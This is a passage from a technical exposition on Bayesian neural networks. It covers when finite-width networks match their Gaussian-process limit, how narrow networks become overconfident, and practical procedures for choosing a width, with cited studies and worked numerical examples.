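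Proving that the posterior mean and variance converge takes an additional step, because f(x) and f(x)² are unbounded. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior mean and variance converge if the averages of f(x) and f(x)² converge under the prior. For one hidden layer, this condition follows directly because the scaled prior gives f(x) the same variance at every width.

The theorem covers classification and non-Gaussian limits, such as the mixtures of the previous section. But the softmax likelihood isn't Gaussian, so the posterior isn't either, and the formulas above for the mean and variance don't apply.

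Hron and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian priors, the posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights, rescaled to have unit prior variance, converges to the prior, except for the output bias. In a very wide network, the data determine the function through tiny adjustments to many weights, so each weight remains about as uncertain as it was under the prior. Comparing weight distributions is therefore a poor way to judge how close a network is to its limit. Hron and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on functions instead.

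To check the theorem, they used rejection sampling to draw exact samples from the posteriors of networks with three hidden layers of erf units. At each width, they drew two million weight settings from the prior and accepted each with probability equal to its likelihood, scaled to be at most 1. They accepted 3,187, 6,796, 8,348 and 8,596 settings at widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. As the width grew, the sample means and covariances at 100 test inputs approached those of the GP. The accepted share estimates the denominator E[ℓ(f)], and it changes little between widths 100 and 1,000. The check is limited to a small data set because the accepted share soon becomes minute as observations are added.

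The theorem gives no rate. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, supply one. As in the kurtosis calculation, the outputs of a finite network are Gaussian once the hidden values are given. For one hidden layer without an output bias their covariance is

(σᵥ²/H) Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)

A finite network is a mixture of GPs whose kernels are estimates of the limiting kernel from H random units, and these estimates vary less around it as H grows. Celli and Peccati use this to bound the total variation distance between the finite network's posterior and the GP's. This distance is the largest difference between the two posteriors in the probability of any event, such as the output falling in a given interval. At fixed depth and for a fixed set of inputs, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/H if the limiting covariance matrix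 is not degenerate. The constant in front of 1/H depends on the kernel and the inputs, so the rate alone is not enough to choose a width.

Both results assume a fixed data set size n. If the data set grows in proportion to the width, the GP limit fails, and the calculations in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) suggest that a Student-t process replaces it.

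### Where the yardstick is blind

With fixed variances, the observed outputs y affect the GP's mean but not its error bar. In the worked example, the function variance at x = 0 is 0.070 whether the outputs are 1 and 1 or −10 and 10, even though a function with a prior standard deviation of 1 at those inputs would almost never reach ±10.

The outputs do affect how probable the data are under the model. *Regression* gives the logarithm of that probability, the log marginal likelihood, as

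−½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π

If the data came from the model, the quantity yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y would average n, which is 2 here. It is 1.5 for the outputs 1 and 1, and 289 for −10 and 10. Checking it takes almost no extra computation once the matrix has been factorised, and a very large value means the error bars are unreliable.

A less obvious error is a kernel with the wrong length-scale. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then made predictions with the wrong length-scale, choosing the remaining parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly away from each point. With a length-scale of 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated most of the variation as noise. Both sets of error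 bars are exact Bayesian answers for their own kernel. In a neural network, the scale of the hidden weights plays the role of the length-scale. Finite networks also predict better than the infinite one in some of the regression experiments in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Williams handled unknown variances by sampling them and averaging over the samples. The kernel formula already averages over the weights exactly, so only a handful of variances need sampling, which is much easier than sampling thousands of weights. For the output scale alone, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, avoid sampling by placing an inverse-gamma prior on σᵥ², which gives a Student-t process with an exact posterior.

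In the two-point example, suppose that σᵥ² has an inverse-gamma prior with shape 2 and scale 1, which keeps its mean at 1, and that the noise variance is 0.01σᵥ². The function variance is then the GP's function variance multiplied by the posterior mean of σᵥ², which is (1 + Q/2)/2 with Q = yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y. At x = 0 the result is 0.062 for outputs of 1 and 1, and 5.1 for outputs of −10 and 10. The variance now depends on the size of the outputs, but the kernel alone still determines how it varies across inputs.

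## Recognising a network with too few units

A network with few hidden units usually has narrower error bars than an infinitely wide one. It has few coefficients, so a moderate amount of data determines them closely. It may also be unable to represent the true function, in which case the data determine a wrong one just as closely.

### The variance that H fixed features allow

A one-hidden-layer network with fixed hidden weights is a Bayesian linear regression on H features. An output bias would add one more feature, but the calculation below omits it.

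Let Φ be the matrix with n rows and H columns that holds the value of each hidden unit at each training input. Each output weight has prior variance σᵥ²/H, so the function values at the training inputs have the prior covariance matrix

K = (σᵥ²/H) ΦΦᵀ

With fixed features the model is a GP, and the formulas of the previous section give the posterior covariance at the training inputs:

K − K(K + s²I)⁻¹K = s²K(K + s²I)⁻¹

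To check the equality, write the first K as K(K + s²I)⁻¹(K + s²I) and subtract. The function variances are the diagonal entries of this matrix. Their sum is its trace, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. If K has eigenvalues λᵢ, then

sum of function variances = s² Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + s²)

Since Φ has H columns, at most H of the eigenvalues are above zero, and every fraction is below 1. The function variances at the n training inputs therefore sum to at most s²H, and their average is at most s²H/n.

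With 20 hidden units, 500 training points and noise variance 0.25, the posterior variances of the function at the training points sum to at most 5, so they average at most 0.01. The typical standard deviation of the function there is therefore at most 0.1, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. This bound holds for any Gaussian prior on the output weights, however wide, and for any choice of hidden weights. The variance at individual points can exceed the average, especially at the edge of the data.

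A low bound does not by itself show that a network has too few units, because a GP can be just as certain. The sum of the fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + s²) is the model's effective number of parameters, and it can be small for a GP with a smooth kernel. For 500 inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 10, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the same noise, it is roughly a dozen. The average function variance is then about 0.006, which is within the bound for 20 features. If the length-scale is 0.1 instead of 1, so that the function varies ten times as fast, the effective number is nearly 90 and the average variance is about 0.044, more than four times the bound for 20 fixed features. The number of units that counts as too few therefore depends on how complicated the function might be under the GP, given the data.

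### Away from the data

The bound covers only the training inputs, but having too few output weights affects the error bar everywhere. The function's value at a new input is a combination of the same H output weights, so once the training data have determined all of them, that value is determined too, even if the input is far from any observation.

Researchers who approximate GPs with a finite number of features call this variance starvation. They usually use cosines with random frequencies as features, so the approximation is a one-hidden-layer network with cosine units and frozen hidden weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example with 500 such features, in which the data use up the available degrees of freedom and uncertainty away from the data falls. According to *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021),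 the overconfidence sets in when the observations outnumber the degrees of freedom, but it can start at fewer observations than there are features. In an example with 2,000 features from *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), predictions away from the data are already visibly worse at 1,000 observations. Random features partly duplicate one another, which is probably why their number overstates the model's degrees of freedom.

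### The variance from uncertain hidden weights

A real BNN also has uncertain hidden weights, and the bound leaves these out. Let U stand for all the hidden weights and biases. By the law of total variance,

Var[f(x)] = E[Var(f(x) | U)] + Var(E[f(x) | U])

where both outer operations run over the posterior of U. The bound limits the first term, since it holds for every U. The second term measures how much the prediction changes from one plausible set of features to another, and the bound says nothing about it.

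In a small network the second term can be the whole of the error bar. Suppose the data follow y = |x| exactly, with plenty of observations beyond −1 and 1 and none in between. A network with two ReLU units and an output bias fits them perfectly with the function

f(x) = p + max(0, x − p) + max(0, −x − p)

for any p between 0 and 1. This function is |x| with the bottom cut off at height p, so f(0) = p. If the hidden weights are frozen at p = 0.5, the data determine the output weights and the bias completely, and the function variance at 0 is zero. If p can vary and every value is equally probable, the standard deviation at 0 is 0.29.

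Both terms can be roughly counted at the training inputs. With plenty of data, a network is approximately linear in all its parameters near its best fit, so the trace argument applies with the number of parameters in place of H. A tanh network with one input and 20 hidden units has 61 parameters, which raises the limit on the average variance in the example above from 0.01 to about 0.03. With ten inputs it has 241 parameters and the limit is about 0.12. A ReLU network has one redundant parameter per hidden unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. This reduces the count from 61 to 41 with a single input. Unlike the bound for fixed features, this limit is an approximation, and it fails when the posterior contains several quite different fits.

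The list of J candidate settings of the hidden weights that Fisher and Marzouk used can capture several different fits. Averaging the linear regressions gives an exact mixture of Gaussians as the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; mⱼ(x), s² + vⱼ(x))

Here mⱼ(x) and vⱼ(x) are the mean and function variance from the linear regression on the features of candidate j. If the candidates are equally probable beforehand, the weight πⱼ is proportional to the candidate's marginal likelihood. The variance of the mixture is

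s² + Σⱼ πⱼ vⱼ(x) + Σⱼ πⱼ (mⱼ(x) − m(x))²

where m(x) is the overall mean. The last two sums are the two terms of the law of total variance, and an approximation built around one good candidate keeps only the first of them.

The size of the missing part depends on how many candidates have appreciable weight. Marginal likelihoods multiply over the data, so small differences in fit compound. If one candidate's log marginal likelihood is 0.1 higher per observation than another's, its weight is about 22,000 times as large after 100 observations.

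Fisher and Marzouk counted the candidates with weight above one in a million, using networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, ReLU units without biases, and a noise variance of 0.01. Width and data set size ranged from half the number of inputs to twice that number. With many more units than data points, many random candidates fit the data well and share the weight. With many more data points than units, no candidate fits well, and many are about equally poor. When the width is close to the number of data points, a few candidates do much better than the rest. In that case, the predictive distribution often had a single peak and a smaller variance.

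The single peak is partly an effect of the method. A list of 200,000 random settings covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, and the variance changed with the length of the list, although the pattern in the number of candidates was similar with only 20. Fisher and Marzouk therefore also constructed 1,000 candidates to fit the training data as well as possible, and these produced several distinct peaks even where the width equalled the number of data points. They conclude that approximations with a single peak are overconfident. A narrow network's error bar can therefore be too small because of the inference method, which adding units would not fix. A later section covers this problem.

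### When the network can represent the true function

If the network can produce the true function, its error bars shrink as data arrive, and they should, because its predictions approach the truth at the same rate.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this case for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the posterior concentrates on a single function as the amount of data grows, the function variance at every input goes to zero. The weights can remain uncertain however much data there is, because some changes to them, such as swapping two hidden units, leave the function the same.

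Extra units give the weights another way to vary without changing the function. Suppose the truth contains one ReLU unit with input weights u and output weight v, and the network has two units to represent it. The first can take weights √c u and √c v, and the second √(1−c) u and √(1−c) v, for any c between 0 and 1. Together they reproduce the original unit exactly. The sum of squared weights is also the same for every c, so a Gaussian prior gives every split the same density. With five inputs, the posterior for c under Rügamer's theory has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.19, however much data there are. This posterior comes from the geometry of the weight space and does not depend on the prior variance.

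Rügamer checked the theory on data generated by a network with five inputs and five hidden units, with noise variance 1. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 units, and the training sets ran from 64 to 16,384 points. In the five-unit networks, the predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. By the parameter count above, a five-unit network of this kind has 25 parameters that matter, so its average function variance should be about 0.024 at 1,024 points and 0.0015 at 16,384, and variances this small are correct for it.

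Widening a network that has too few units doesn't stop its error bars from shrinking as data accumulate, since the posterior of a wider network that contains the truth also concentrates on the truth. The spread of the weights doesn't show whether a network is overconfident, because the weights can be very uncertain while the function is almost certain.

### When it cannot

If no setting of the weights gives the true function, the posterior settles on the setting that comes closest as more data are added. The function variance still shrinks towards zero, but the error from this mismatch remains.

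For example, let the true function be x² for x between −1 and 1, with evenly spread inputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A network with H ReLU units and an output bias produces a line with at most H bends. For even H, the best fit has H + 1 straight pieces of equal width and a root-mean-square error of 0.298/(H + 1)². The ReLU parameter count is 2H + 1, so the typical function standard deviation is about 0.1 × √((2H + 1)/n), where n is the number of data points. The table gives the n at which this standard deviation has shrunk to the error of the best fit.

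| Hidden units | Smallest possible error | Data points at which the error bar is equally small |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 630 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 35,000 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 900,000 |

These figures are rough because they treat the network as linear near its best fit, but they show that whether a width is too small depends on the amount of data. Two units are enough for 20 observations of this parabola and far too few for 5,000. More data makes the overconfidence worse, with the typical error rising from ten times the typical function standard deviation at 5,000 points to a hundred times at 500,000. Every network in the table is wrong about the function, though with 20 units few people will have enough data to notice. With less noise the error bars shrink sooner, so halving the noise standard deviation divides every number in the last column by four.

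A function of one input is also an easy case. With many inputs, a network can need many more units to reach a given accuracy, so a width that looks generous may be too small.

If the noise variance is unknown, its estimate can include the network's misfit. For the two-unit network with plenty of data, the estimated noise variance would be about 0.0111 instead of the true 0.01, a difference that is easy to overlook. At x = 1, where the misfit is largest, the nominal 95 per cent interval for a new observation would still cover about 90 per cent of observations. The much narrower interval for the function would not contain its true value there.

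In some applications the data have almost no noise that could mask the misfit. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, consider fast models that imitate slow simulations, such as quantum-chemical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms. The simulation gives nearly the same answer every time, the model is too simple to match all the answers, and there are many more training points than parameters. They show that the standard posterior then has almost no parameter uncertainty, and that the average log probability it assigns to the true answers falls without limit as the noise shrinks.

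Their remedy requires the parameter distribution to cover every training point. For each point, they find the parameters that pass exactly through it and otherwise fit the data as well as possible. The spread of these solutions gives the error bar. For a straight line fitted to the parabola above, ordinary Bayesian regression gives the horizontal line y = 1/3, so its prediction at x = 0 is 1/3 with an error bar that tends to zero. The lines that pass through the individual points give predictions at x = 0 from 0 to 0.5, which includes the true value of 0. Swinburne and Perez found that the method bounded the test errors well on data sets with up to about a thousand features, and that fitting took about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian regression. Their efficient version is for linear models, so it would suit a neural network only if its hidden weights were frozen.

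Underfitted models can give uncertainty estimates that are too small or too large. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) found this by comparing a range of methods on a target with both slow and rapid variation. One method, evidential deep learning, was underconfident because of its training objective.

### Telling the two cases apart

The residuals, the differences between the observations and the predictions, can be used to tell whether a network has converged to the true function or only to the closest approximation it can represent. The error bars cannot, because they shrink in both cases.

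The overall size of the residuals is an insensitive test for too few units. In the two-unit example, the misfit adds 11 per cent to the mean squared residual. With n observations, this average has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/n), so the excess would reach two standard deviations only at about 660 points. The error bars are too narrow from about 46 points onward. The test also requires knowing the true noise variance.

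The pattern of the residuals is more informative. A line with two bends lies below the parabola near the ends of each piece and above it in the middle, so the residuals are mostly positive in some ranges of x and mostly negative in others. If one averages the residuals within each of about ten ranges of x, the misfit should start to show at around 100 points, even if the noise variance is estimated. With many inputs it is harder to know which ranges to compare. One can plot the residuals against each input or against the predictions, but these plots may not show a misfit that involves several inputs at once. A poor fit also lowers the marginal likelihood, which a later section uses to choose between architectures.

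Another check is to fit networks of different widths to growing data sets. *Know What You Don't Flow* (2026), a particle-physics paper, did this with Bayesian generative networks that had 64 or 256 units per hidden layer (about 1.3 and 6.4 million parameters), using training sets of 2,500 to 2.4 million collision events. On small training sets the wider network had the larger uncertainty, as is commonly claimed. However, the paper attributes the difference to known instabilities in training Bayesian networks with far more parameters than data, so the result is doubtful evidence for a benefit of width. At around 100,000 events, the two networks' uncertainties changed with the amount of data in the same way.

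Both uncertainties departed slightly from this trend once the number of events was comparable to the number of parameters. The paper suggests that the uncertainties then included some of the networks' own misfit. An exact posterior with a fixed noise variance would keep shrinking. A levelling-off like this may therefore indicate too little capacity, but the approximation to the posterior could also cause it.

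In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal tested the claim that there is no need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. He used HMC, then known as hybrid Monte Carlo, on several real and synthetic problems, including a simulated robot arm. Large networks gave good results on small data sets when the priors had a sensible limit as the network grew. Neal expects maximum likelihood to overfit drastically with so many units. The large networks' good predictions remove the main reason to choose a small network, but they don't show that their error bars are the right size.

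## How wide is wide enough

Fifty units in each hidden layer can be enough for a network to have nearly the same error bars as its limiting GP. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018) found this on most of the small regression problems they tried in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. On one data set the network and the GP disagreed, and the network predicted better. In later experiments, some narrower networks also predicted better than their GP. A network can therefore predict best at a much smaller width than it needs to behave like its GP.

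### Networks of 50 units against the GP

Matthews and colleagues first tested the prior. They evaluated 2,000 random ReLU networks at 10 inputs and drew 2,000 sets of function values from the GP at the same inputs. They compared the two collections using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the collections' averages of any function in a large family of smooth test functions. The discrepancy shrank with width at every depth, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Networks with unequal layer widths, such as 50, 100 and 150 units in successive layers, also approached the GP, as the paper's theorem predicts whenever every layer keeps growing.

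The posterior comparison used a network with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, a typical size for the smaller BNNs of the time, sampled with HMC combined with a second method. The posterior means and two-standard-deviation bands nearly matched the GP's on a one-dimensional problem and on two 100-point benchmarks. On a four-point problem, the network's log marginal likelihood was within 1 of the GP's, too small a difference to affect a choice between models.

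Another test used data from a random network of the same kind, with 10 training points and four input components. The network's posterior for the function was slightly more concentrated than the GP's, which is the direction one would expect for data from the network's own prior.

The exception was a data set on the drag of yacht hulls, with six input variables and 100 training points. The network and the GP made clearly different predictions for the 208 test points, and the network's average log likelihood was significantly higher. Both models used the noise and weight variances that maximised the GP's marginal likelihood, so the settings were not tuned to favour the network. Matthews and colleagues warn against extrapolating to large data sets, which required too much computation for their sampler.

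### What the convergence rates say about H

Theory gives the rate of convergence more readily than the number of units needed. For Gaussian weights, *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian Processes* (Trevisan, 2023) proves that the distance between the network's outputs and the GP's at a finite set of inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/H, provided the limiting covariance matrix is not degenerate. A seminar abstract by Trevisan (2025) announces an extension to exact posteriors. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) proves matching lower bounds at a single input, so the best of these rates cannot be improved there.

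The known constants in these rates are often very large. Celli gives explicit bounds for general weights. With one hidden layer and one input, the bound contains the factor 7 × 2²⁰, about 7 million, although one of the two distances it covers is at most 1. With 10 inputs, the corresponding bound contains a factor of 10¹⁶. Celli notes that the bounds are looser than necessary in several special cases because they cover many kinds of weights and activation functions.

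A more usable constant appears in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, which adapts an earlier bound for networks with Gaussian weights to one hidden layer. The distance it uses pairs each random draw of the network's n outputs with a draw from the GP, as closely as possible, and takes the root-mean-square gap between them. This distance is at most C/√H, where

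C = √( E‖σᵥ² h hᵀ − K‖² / λ )

Here h is the vector of one hidden unit's values at the n inputs, K is the GP's covariance matrix without the output bias, λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of K, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how much a single unit's contribution to the kernel varies. The eigenvalue λ is small when some combination of the function values has almost no variance under the GP, which happens when two inputs are close together.

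The table gives the bound for ReLU units when the hidden weights and biases have variance 1 and σᵥ² = 1. C is about 4.2 for inputs at −1 and 1, and about 137 for inputs at 1 and 1.1.

| Width H | Bound for inputs −1 and 1 | Bound for inputs 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

The function values have standard deviations of about 1, and independent draws from the network and the GP would be only about 2 apart. The bound is therefore informative for the distant pair at 100 units, but uninformative for the close pair even at 1,000. The network is probably not much further from the GP at the close pair, because its values at those two points differ by only about 0.07 on average. The bound deteriorates for close pairs because it divides by the eigenvalue, and real data sets contain many such pairs.

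The number of inputs, n, also matters. For polynomial activation functions, the paper proves that the constant grows no faster than √n, so the total distance is at most a fixed multiple of √(n/H). This bound is useful only if the width H is large compared with n. The error per input stays below a fixed multiple of 1/√H however many inputs there are. The proof requires a kernel matrix of limited rank, which polynomial activations give but ReLU and erf do not.

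The total discrepancy across the training inputs is the safer guide for error bars. The posterior is conditioned on all n training outputs, so small discrepancies at many inputs can add up to a large one in the posterior. A network with 200 units may be close to its GP with 20 training points and noticeably different with 2,000. This is consistent with the GP limit failing when the data set grows in proportion to the width.

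### Narrow networks that predict better than the GP

Widening a network from a few units gives it more capacity and also brings its prior closer to a GP's, so a plot of performance against width mixes the two effects. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) separated them in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* by using deep Gaussian processes, where each unit is a function drawn from a GP, so even a layer of one unit can represent very complicated functions. They proved that a deep GP also becomes an ordinary GP as its layers widen. Since extra units add no capacity, any change in its predictions with width comes from the change in the prior.

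They sampled the posteriors with NUTS, a self-tuning version of HMC, on six standard regression data sets of at most 1,000 points. All widths had the same prior covariances, and the noise and weight variances again maximised the GP's marginal likelihood. Deep GPs generally had the best test log likelihood with one or two units per layer, and it fell almost steadily as they widened. BNNs with one hidden layer were usually best at 8 to 16 units. Narrower ones probably had too few features for the data, and the scores of wider ones declined towards the GP's.

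These data sets are small, and we shouldn't expect an optimum of 16 units to carry over to larger ones. Pleiss and Cunningham also trained ordinary image classifiers, with a fixed penalty on large weights, and found the best accuracy at roughly 500 to 1,000 units. When the penalty was very weak, wider networks tended to do better. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) also found that the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent rose with width towards the GP's. Those networks are single fits, so the results are weak evidence about averaging over a posterior.

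Test log likelihood depends on both the accuracy of the mean prediction and the size of the error bar. A network with 16 units could beat its GP because its mean is closer to the truth, even if its error bars are no better. The experiments support choosing a moderate width for prediction, but they are weaker evidence about calibration.

Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) instead compared finite and infinitely wide BNNs on data whose source they controlled. They drew 200 functions of one input from a GP for each of several kernels and settings, and fitted BNNs with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 erf or ReLU units. In some cases the limiting GP was exactly the process that generated the data. In others it had the wrong kernel, or the right kind of kernel with the wrong variances.

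The expected log score is highest when the predicted distribution is the true one, and in the matched case the GP's posterior predictive distribution is the true one. A finite network's expected score can therefore approach the GP's as the network widens, but cannot exceed it. In mismatched cases, Yao and colleagues found that finite networks could have both a better log likelihood and a smaller squared error than the limiting GP. This advantage grew with the mismatch and disappeared as the networks widened. They saw similar trends on real data, where some mismatch is unavoidable.

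Tuning the GP would remove part of this advantage. Yao and colleagues fixed the weight variances in advance on a grid, whereas a practitioner would normally estimate them, which can correct a wrong amplitude or length-scale. However, the GPs in the other two studies had tuned variances and finite networks still beat them on some data, so tuning a few variances evidently doesn't give a GP everything that a finite network can learn.

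### How a finite network adapts its kernel

A finite network is a mixture of GPs with different kernels, so conditioning on the observed outputs can give some kernels more weight than others. Pleiss and Cunningham write the posterior mean as an average over these data-dependent kernels. As the network widens, the kernels converge to a single kernel that does not depend on the observed outputs.

On data from a noisy step function, a deep GP with one unit learned a kernel with long-range correlations on the flat parts and short-range correlations at the jump. The limiting kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so its correlations cannot change between the flat parts and the jump, and the wide model fitted the step badly.

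One can work out roughly how far a network's kernel moves. Take a network without an output bias and let S be the variance of f(x) given its hidden weights, with prior mean k. For ReLU units the prior variance of S is 5k²/H, which follows from the kurtosis calculation for the scaled prior. After one observation y at x with noise variance s², the posterior mean of S shifts by approximately its prior variance times the slope of the log probability of y with respect to S:

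shift in S ≈ (5k²/H) × ½ [ y²/(k + s²)² − 1/(k + s²) ]

With k = 1 and little noise, this is 2.5(y² − 1)/H. An output within one prior standard deviation of zero lowers the variance, and one further out raises it. For y = 3, the rise is 2 per cent with 1,000 units and a little under 20 per cent with 100. A larger S usually widens the error bars at inputs without data, so a finite network's error bars, unlike the GP's, can widen after a surprising output.

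The same approximation applies to the earlier two-point GP example, with observations at −1 and 1 and noise variance 0.01. If both outputs are 1, the network's prior variance of 1 at those inputs shifts by about −0.5/H, which is negligible at 100 units. If the outputs are −10 and 10, the shift is about 320/H, or 3 per cent with 10,000 units and about 30 per cent with 1,000. A network can therefore be wide enough for one set of outputs and too narrow for another, even with the same inputs and noise. Several surprising observations that favour the same kernels shift the kernel in the same direction, which is another reason the necessary width grows with n.

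The scatter of the kernels also gives finite networks heavier tails, seen earlier as positive excess kurtosis. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that every even moment of the outputs, from the fourth upwards, is at least as large as that of the GP with the same covariances. Extreme outputs are therefore more probable under the finite network's prior than under the GP.

Yao and colleagues examined these tails by splitting functions into cosines of different frequencies. Draws from narrow networks had extreme coefficients more often than draws from the GP, both before and after fitting. Yao and colleagues also generated data sets from each prior and calculated how probable they were under the true process. Narrow networks more often produced data sets that were either very probable or very improbable.

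Yao and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the networks' prior to test whether they mattered, and predictions got worse. When they removed the high frequencies from the data instead, the finite networks gave these frequencies less weight than the GP did. This suggests that finite networks can give high frequencies more or less weight depending on the data. Both experiments used functions of a single input, and they leave open how the best width depends on the size of the data set.

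A heavier-tailed prior can narrow the network's error bars once a suitable kernel can be inferred from the data, and widen them when the outputs are larger than expected. Matching the GP's error bars therefore makes sense only if the GP's kernel suits the data.

### When the outputs grow with the width

*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) shows that a network can keep adapting its kernel at any width if the likelihood changes with the width. It uses large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. The rare event here is an output of size √H times some fixed value h. Its prior probability falls roughly as exp(−H I(h)), where I is called the rate function. The theory assigns a penalty to every possible kernel, which is zero for the limiting GP's kernel and positive for any other. I(h) is the smallest possible sum of a kernel's penalty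 and the GP's usual penalty for h under that kernel.

They then multiply the log-likelihood by H and apply it to the output divided by √H. For squared error this looks unusual, but it rearranges into something familiar:

exp( −(H/2) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ)/√H − yᵢ)² ) = exp( −½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − √H yᵢ)² )

The right-hand side is the ordinary likelihood with noise variance 1 and every observed output multiplied by √H. The prior on f stays the same size, so the scaled outputs become less likely under it as the network widens. In the formula for the shift in S, replacing y by √H y cancels the factor 1/H, so the shift no longer vanishes in the limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hron and colleagues, which requires the same likelihood at every width.

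In the limit the posterior concentrates on the kernel κ that minimises the sum of the prior's large-deviation rate function at κ and ½ yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y, where I is now the identity matrix. The second term is the negative of the data-fit part of the GP's log marginal likelihood. The determinant part drops out because it doesn't grow with H. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the chosen kernel differs from the limiting GP's kernel unless all the outputs are zero.

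They tested the theory on a ReLU network with one hidden layer and six observations of a step from 0 to 1. At 128 units the rescaling turns the step into one from 0 to 11.3, which is eight prior standard deviations at x = 1. They sampled the posterior at x = 5, well outside the data:

| Likelihood | Quantity sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | f(5) | 1.879 | 1.977 |
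| Rescaled | f(5)/√128 | 1.936 | 0.187 |

Almost all of the rescaled posterior's apparent tenfold gain in certainty comes from dividing by √128, which is 11.3. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation would have fallen from 1.977 to 0.175. Adapting the kernel moved the mean by about 3 per cent and widened the error bar by about 7 per cent, and some of that may be sampling error. Predictions with the fixed and adapted kernels agreed near the data but differed further away.

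For a network with an ordinary likelihood, the study is mainly useful as a warning about scale. Leaving the outputs with large numerical values, or setting the output-weight variance far too low, effectively produces the rescaled problem, and even a very wide network may then not match its GP. Standardising the outputs avoids most of this. The earlier check on yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y can detect what remains, but if one has already tuned σᵥ to the data, the check will look normal even when the shape of the kernel is wrong.

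### Doubling the width until the error bars settle

No theorem gives a usable width, so the practical approach is to fit networks of increasing width, for example doubling from 16 units, and compare their error bars. The prior must follow the 1/H scaling, and the activation function, noise variance and sampler must stay the same. At each width, one records the standard deviation of the function, excluding noise, at a fixed set of inputs near the data, in gaps in the data and beyond the data. The inputs near the data are the least informative, because the observations largely determine the error bars there at any width.

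The change at the last doubling of width indicates how far the limit still is. If the standard deviation at some input differs from the GP's by an amount proportional to 1/H, where H is the width, each doubling halves the difference, so the remaining difference equals the last change. For example, if the last doubling changed the standard deviation by 5 per cent, roughly another 5 per cent remains. If the difference shrinks only as 1/√H, about 2.4 times the last change remains.

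Sampling error limits how small a change one can detect. A standard deviation estimated from M independent posterior samples has a relative error of about 1/√(2M), which is 5 per cent for 200 samples and 2 per cent for 1,250. Successive HMC samples are correlated, so more are needed. Stopping when the change falls below 5 per cent is reasonable with about a thousand effectively independent samples, but with 50 the decision would depend mostly on noise.

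With up to a few thousand training points, one can compute the GP's error bars directly and compare them with the networks'. If the networks' error bars match one another but not the GP's, the likely causes are a kernel mismatch (such as the factor of two in the arc-cosine formula or a missing output bias) or a sampler that hasn't converged. If the error bars away from the data grow by about 40 per cent each time the width doubles, the variance is doubling too, and the 1/H scaling is missing.

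The procedure needs a sampler that comes close to the exact posterior. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) shows that the predictions of a very wide network can return to the prior under mean-field inference. The error bars would then settle at the wrong size.

Once the error bars stop changing with width, the GP-like predictions still need to be tested on held-out data. One computes the log score, the average of log p(y | x, D) over the held-out observations, for the GP and for each network. For a network, one averages the predictive density over the posterior samples and then takes the logarithm. The models should be compared by the difference in log score at each point, because some points are hard for every model. If these differences have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, then 200 points give a standard error of 0.057, so the evidence that either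 model predicts better is weak.

If the GP scores as well as the best network, there is no reason to widen further. The GP is the simpler choice for small data sets, and a network at the settled width can replace it when the matrix calculation takes too much computation. If a narrower network scores clearly higher, its ability to adapt is probably worth more than agreement with the GP, and that width is the better choice. A GP with a different activation function or weight scale is worth trying first, though, since a better kernel may close the gap with much less computation. The best held-out score among several widths is also slightly too high, because some of its lead is luck, so a fresh set of observations gives a fairer estimate of how well the chosen network predicts.

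## Choosing the depth

As the layers of a network get wider, the network approaches a particular Gaussian process (GP). Adding a layer changes which GP it approaches and, at a fixed width, moves the network further from that limit. The claim that extra layers raise uncertainty towards the GP is therefore ill-defined, because the GP is different at each depth. In infinitely wide networks, an extra layer can widen or narrow the error bars, depending on the variances of the weights and biases.

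### The kernel, layer by layer

Suppose every bias has variance σ_b² and every weight has variance σ_w²/H, where H is the width of the layer the weight comes from. For weights from the input, the number of input components d replaces H. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* gives the limiting kernel as a recursion, which starts from the covariance of the weighted inputs to the first hidden layer:

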